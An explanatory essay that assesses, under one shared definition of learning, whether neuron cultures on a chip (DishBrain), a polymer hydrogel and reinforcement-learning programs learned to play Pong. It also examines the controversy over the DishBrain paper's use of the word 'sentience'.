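In the arcade game Pong, a ball bounces around a screen and the player moves a paddle up and down one edge to hit it back. Software counts the hits, so nobody's impression of the player affects the score. Researchers have connected living neurons, a water-filled gel and computer programs to one-player versions of the game. An assessor can therefore ask whether each of the three learned, using the same measure for all of them.

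These studies are already published, so she can't write her criteria before the results exist. But she can use one definition for all three players. Suppose she says that a player has learned if:

- the same individual plays better later than it did earlier
- what reached it during earlier play caused the improvement
- a general change, such as a clearer signal or a more active paddle, doesn't explain the improvement.

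The last condition excludes effects comparable to hot motors and tired muscles. The definition doesn't mention cells or require a player to know that it is playing a game. The main measure is rally length, the number of hits before a miss.

### Neurons on a chip

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, describe a system they call DishBrain. They grew roughly a million brain cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip with about 26,000 tiny electrodes that can stimulate cells and record their activity. The game works like this:

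1. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" area stimulate the cells. The choice of electrode depends on where the ball is relative to the paddle, and the pulses speed up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approaches.
2. Software counts the electrical spikes in two "motor" regions. More activity in one region moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down.
3. After a hit, all eight electrodes give the same regular burst for a tenth of a second.
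4. After a miss, the electrodes fire at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball starts again in a random direction.

The feedback is based on the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. Roughly, the theory is that living systems change themselves or their surroundings to make their input less surprising. If this is right, neurons should shift away from patterns of activity that lead to random stimulation.

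Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the following fifteen. They ran 399 sessions, including three kinds of control.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Change in rally length |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Significant rise |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Significant rise |
| A chip with nutrient liquid but no cells | 80 | No significant rise |
| Neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | No significant rise |
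| Random numbers from a computer | 38 | No significant rise |

The human neurons started out worse than the cell-free chips and the random numbers, so part of their improvement might be recovery from a bad start. But in the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of neurons had longer rallies than every control group. The result is less clear for rallies of more than three hits, where the human neurons ended up significantly better than the random numbers but not than the other two controls.

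The chips without cells were an important control because, in pilot work, the software had sometimes registered the electrodes' own pulses as cell activity, and the team had to change how it filtered them out. If leaking pulses had caused the later improvement, these chips should have improved too, but they didn't. More paddle movement doesn't explain the improvement either, because random numbers moved the paddle more than the neurons did but produced no better play. Kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, also didn't improve.

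The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 239 sessions with neurons came from only 20 cultures and the significance tests appear to count each session separately. Two sessions with the same culture provide less evidence about cultures in general than one session with each of two cultures.

### What happens without feedback

In a follow-up experiment of 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues changed what happened after hits and misses. One group of cultures got the full feedback. A "silent" group got no burst after a hit. After a miss, all stimulation to this group stopped for a while before the ball started again in a random direction. In the "no feedback" group, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. This group still received stimulation that depended on the ball's position.

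Only the group with full feedback improved significantly over time, so information about the ball was not enough for improvement. The silent group, however, outperformed the group without feedback in the last fifteen minutes, perhaps because its misses still had a consequence.

But these groups also differed in the amount and kind of stimulation they received. The extra pulses may have changed the cells in a helpful way, whether or not they followed a hit or a miss. An experimenter could test this by adding an unpaired control, as in studies of associative learning. One culture would control its own paddle but receive the feedback from another culture's game. Kagan and colleagues mention stimulation unconnected to the game as an option for future experiments.

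A general effect of the pulses seems unlikely to explain everything, though. The cells settle on the chip at random, and the team chose a layout in which stimulation alone would not push the paddle towards the ball. If the pulses just strengthened every connection between the sensory and motor areas, they would strengthen the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

The evidence for the free energy principle, the theory behind the feedback, is weaker than the evidence for learning. As the theory predicts, the cells' activity became more irregular after random stimulation. But it became even more irregular after silence, and the silent group didn't improve significantly. Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but not conclusive. An assessor can leave open whether the theory is right, because neurons could learn from the feedback even if it is wrong.

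In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) looked for changes inside the cultures by comparing activity at 30 recording sites in the first and last two minutes of each session. Activity at different sites became more strongly correlated during play, but not at rest. This would be expected if the cells were reorganising as they learned. However, the playing sessions lasted twenty minutes and the resting sessions only ten, so the playing cultures had more time to change. The researchers also chose the 30 sites using recordings of play, which may have favoured sites that change during play.

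Kagan, who is also an author of the 2025 paper, works for Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that develops computing systems from living neurons. The company benefits if neuron cultures seem to learn well. This makes replication by an unconnected laboratory more valuable, though it doesn't invalidate the controls. The 2025 paper isn't an independent replication because it uses the same system.

### How a gel stores past stimulation

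Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, tried playing Pong with polyacrylamide, a soft polymer full of water and ions (charged particles). An electric field pulls the ions towards it fairly quickly, but they spread out much more slowly once it is off, so the gel's next response depends on where earlier fields left them.

The researchers demonstrated this by measuring the current through one part of a gel. The current rises as ions collect there. It started at about 0.8 milliamps. A 20-volt field nearby raised it to 2.0 at once, and then to 2.4 as more ions arrived. The current fell back when they switched the field off. When they switched it on again, the current jumped almost straight to 2.4 and kept rising.

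The researchers divided the Pong screen into six regions and gave each one a pair of electrodes. When the ball entered a region, its electrodes applied a field to the matching part of the gel. Three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom. Software then estimated the height at which the current would be greatest and put the paddle there.

Much of the gel's success comes from this arrangement and requires no experience. When the ball is near the top, the field is too, so the current there tends to be high and the paddle goes up. The gels averaged 4.3 hits per rally near the start, far more than in any of the control experiments. Strong and colleagues attribute this head start to the way the software turns currents into paddle positions.

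The average across 21 gels then rose to 5.1 after about 29 minutes. The share of rallies with no hits fell from about 23% to 19%. In the middle of the screen, the paddle's success rate rose from 50% to 60%. At the top, the paddle hardly ever missed, probably because of a bias in the equipment, so there was little room to improve. The researchers excluded data from after 33 minutes because electrolysis was breaking the gels down.

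The difference between early and late rallies was statistically significant (p = 0.0004). The late period ran from about 25 to 33 minutes, which included the peak. An assessor would want to know whether the researchers chose this period before they saw where the peak was.

They also ran three control experiments:

- *Scrambled sensors.* A simulation based on the recorded data swapped the three sensor positions. Rallies barely got above zero hits, and play became worse over time.
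- *Scrambled stimulation.* With real gels, each region of the screen activated the wrong electrodes. There was no significant change over time.
- *No stimulation.* The sensors still controlled the paddle, but the gel received no information about the ball. Rallies reached two hits at most and didn't improve significantly.

### Whether the gel only warmed up

These controls show that the gel needs correct information about the ball to play well, but they don't rule out that it improved only because its signals became clearer. As ions collect, the currents grow, which may make it easier for the software to detect which part of the gel has the most current. The paddle would then follow the ball more accurately even if the gel had stored nothing about how the ball moves. The hot-motor robot raised a similar problem, except that its response got weaker with use instead of stronger.

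With scrambled electrodes, a clearer signal would only send the paddle to the wrong place more reliably. Strong and colleagues likewise attribute the decline in the scrambled-sensor simulation to the paddle moving more precisely but under the wrong interpretation.

They also argue that the gel stored information about the game. Early on, the paddle spent much of its time near the middle. Later it spread its time more evenly over different heights, as the ball did. The researchers treat this growing resemblance as a kind of memory of the ball's movements. But a paddle that follows the ball more accurately will visit the same heights as the ball, whatever the reason for its accuracy.

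An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by stimulating a gel for 25 minutes as if the ball were jumping around at random, then starting a real game. If the gel played as well as one that had been playing all along, it had only warmed up. If it played worse, the gel that had been playing had probably stored something about the game.

The researchers also didn't reward or punish the gel with a special signal after a hit or a miss. Hits still mattered indirectly, because they changed the ball's path. The researchers claim to have shown memory, and describe learning only as a possibility to explore later. The company Process Vision paid for the whole project, and the researchers declare no competing interests.

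### Programs with the same number of rallies

When DishBrain's neurons in a dish took on Pong, Scientific American pointed out that Google DeepMind's programs had mastered the game many years earlier and moved on to harder ones. Khajehnejad and colleagues were interested in how much practice programs need.

The computer programs used three deep reinforcement learning methods: DQN, A2C and PPO. In each, the program tries a move, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the connections in its neural network to earn more reward in future. DQN learns to estimate how good each possible move is, while A2C and PPO more directly adjust how the program chooses moves.

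The cultures played about 69 rallies in a twenty-minute session, so each program got 70. The researchers trained 150 copies of each, starting from different random settings. They also tried three kinds of input:

- an image of 40 by 40 pixels
- four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two ends of the paddle
- two numbers for the ball's position alone, which they intended to resemble the neurons' input.

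With every kind of input, the neurons averaged more hits per rally than the programs. Only the neurons' rally length rose significantly between the first five minutes and the rest of the session. However, one program, A2C, produced significantly more long rallies over time with two of the three inputs. Changing settings such as the learning rate made little difference.

When the researchers trained one copy of each program on images for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the neurons. The programs can therefore learn the game, and their results after 70 rallies are evidence only about how fast they learn.

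The experiment has problems even as a comparison of speed. The simpler inputs were meant to be fairer to the programs, but they seem to leave out information, which could have slowed the programs' learning. In the four-number version, as the paper describes it, the program received only the change in each number since the previous frame, so it could work out how the ball and paddle were moving but not where they were. In the two-number version, the program didn't receive the paddle's position, whereas the neurons' stimulation depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle.

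The image doesn't have this fault, and the programs' rally length didn't improve significantly with it either. But a program that receives 1,600 pixels has to learn which of them matter, while the researchers had already selected the relevant information for the neurons. Neither version gives the programs quite the same task the neurons had.

The result also depends on the choice of programs. Khajehnejad and colleagues tested another program based on active inference, a theory related to the free energy principle, and it learned faster than the three standard methods. It is fair to conclude that these three methods needed many more rallies than the cultures did under these conditions, but not that living neurons learn from less experience than programs in general.

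### One definition for all three

In this table, "not tested" means that these studies report no such test.

| Criterion | Neurons | Gel | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Yes, within 20 minutes | Yes, from 4.3 to 5.1 hits per rally | No significant rise in rally length in 70 rallies, but a clear rise over tens of thousands |
| Dependence on feedback | Only cultures with full feedback improved. Feedback unrelated to a culture's own play not tested | Needs correct ball positions. Signals for hits and misses not tested | Built into the training method. Training without rewards not tested |
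| Retention | Not reliable from one session to the next | Ions stay in place between stimulations. Play after a break not tested | Saved settings would last, but play after a break not tested |
| Transfer to a changed task | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Alternatives excluded | Leaking pulses, more paddle movement, ball information alone | Changes that occur without stimulation | Chance is an unlikely cause of the long-run improvement |
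| Alternatives still open | A general effect of the feedback pulses | A clearer signal | For the slow start, missing information in two of the inputs |

By the definition above, the neurons learned, though this verdict depends on one group's experiments. The programs learned over tens of thousands of rallies, but the right entry for 70 rallies is "not shown under these conditions". The gel gets the same entry because, although it improved and its past affects its responses, nobody has ruled out a clearer signal as the cause of the improvement.

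The assessor should check that she isn't judging the gel more strictly because it is a gel. If neurons had produced the same record, with software that always put the paddle where activity was strongest, she should ask for the same extra test, because their activity might also have grown with stimulation and made the paddle more accurate.

A stricter definition could require a player to learn from the consequences of its own actions. It would then be unclear whether the neurons qualify, because feedback from another culture's game might help them just as much. The programs would still qualify, since their training changes the network according to the rewards its own moves earn. Researchers would have to add consequences to the gel's game before they could test it against this definition.

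The neurons would not pass if learning had to last until the next session. Kagan and colleagues found that cultures seemed to start afresh each time. They suggest this is to be expected because cortical cells aren't specialised for long-term memory. This excuse may be right, but it needs testing, for instance with cells from a part of the brain that is specialised for it. A program would pass easily if someone saved its settings. A gel would be hard to test this way because it starts to break down after about half an hour of play.

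None of the players has passed a test of transfer. A simple test would reverse the controls halfway through, so that whatever moved the paddle up now moves it down. A player that learns from its mistakes should get much worse and then gradually recover. The gel probably wouldn't recover, because nothing in the set-up would correct it. Strong and colleagues themselves expect the gel's performance to drop if the same software were used for a different goal.

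### The dispute over "sentience"

Some critics objected to describing the neurons' task as Pong. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' website, called the game essentially a metaphor, because someone could display the same signals as Pong or as hundreds of other things. The objection is fair against anyone who imagines that the cells see a ball, but it doesn't affect the verdict on learning, because judging learning requires only an input, an output and a score. The same objection would also apply to a program that receives two numbers.

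The word "sentience" in the paper's title was more controversial. Kagan and colleagues defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition they took from earlier work by Friston and others. Most readers would take it to mean that the cells feel something. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) welcomed the research but described the results as simple circuit responses, not the science-fiction idea of intelligence in a dish.

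Thirty researchers replied in the same journal with *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the original paper had received positive media coverage but also a widespread negative reaction from scientists, and they set out to explain that reaction. Two of them wrote the text, and the others commented on it and signed. The number of signatures is good evidence that the wording bothered many neuroscientists, though it doesn't settle whether the cells learned.

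Kagan and his co-authors replied that they had taken care not to oversell their work and had made no claims about treatments or cures. They agreed that accurate communication matters and invited other scientists to help develop standard definitions. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* pursued that aim in 2024.

In a separate commentary, Kagan's group distinguished sentience, as they use the word, from consciousness. According to *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), the group supported this distinction with studies of blindsight, in which people respond to things they don't consciously see. The distinction makes the group's position consistent, but it also confirms that the title of their DishBrain paper claims much less than it seems to. Milford and colleagues suspect that DishBrain isn't conscious, but they worry that more advanced versions could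 suffer, and they recommend caution. We can learn little about that risk from whether a system gets better at hitting a ball.

The gel responds to electrical stimulation, and its response depends on an internal arrangement of ions that adapts to earlier stimulation. If pulses from eight electrodes count as sensory impressions for neurons, fields from six pairs of electrodes should count for the gel. The gel is then sentient by the short definition, although Strong and colleagues never call it that. The programs also meet this definition, since they respond to an image and adjust their connections.

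Kagan and colleagues also say that sentient behaviour requires two processes. The system must learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and it must infer from its input when to act in a certain way. To exclude the gel for lacking the second process, a defender would have to show that the neurons make an inference that the gel does not. It would not be enough to point out that software chooses where the gel's paddle goes, because software also turns the neurons' spikes into paddle movements. The programs would be harder to exclude, because they learn to choose actions from their input.

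Anyone who uses the short definition should therefore call all three players sentient, or none. Calling only the neurons sentient would make an exception based on their origin. It would be consistent to call all three sentient, but then no one could infer from the word whether a system might feel pain, which is what most people want to know when they hear it. "Responsive" or "adaptive" would describe the same results without raising that question.
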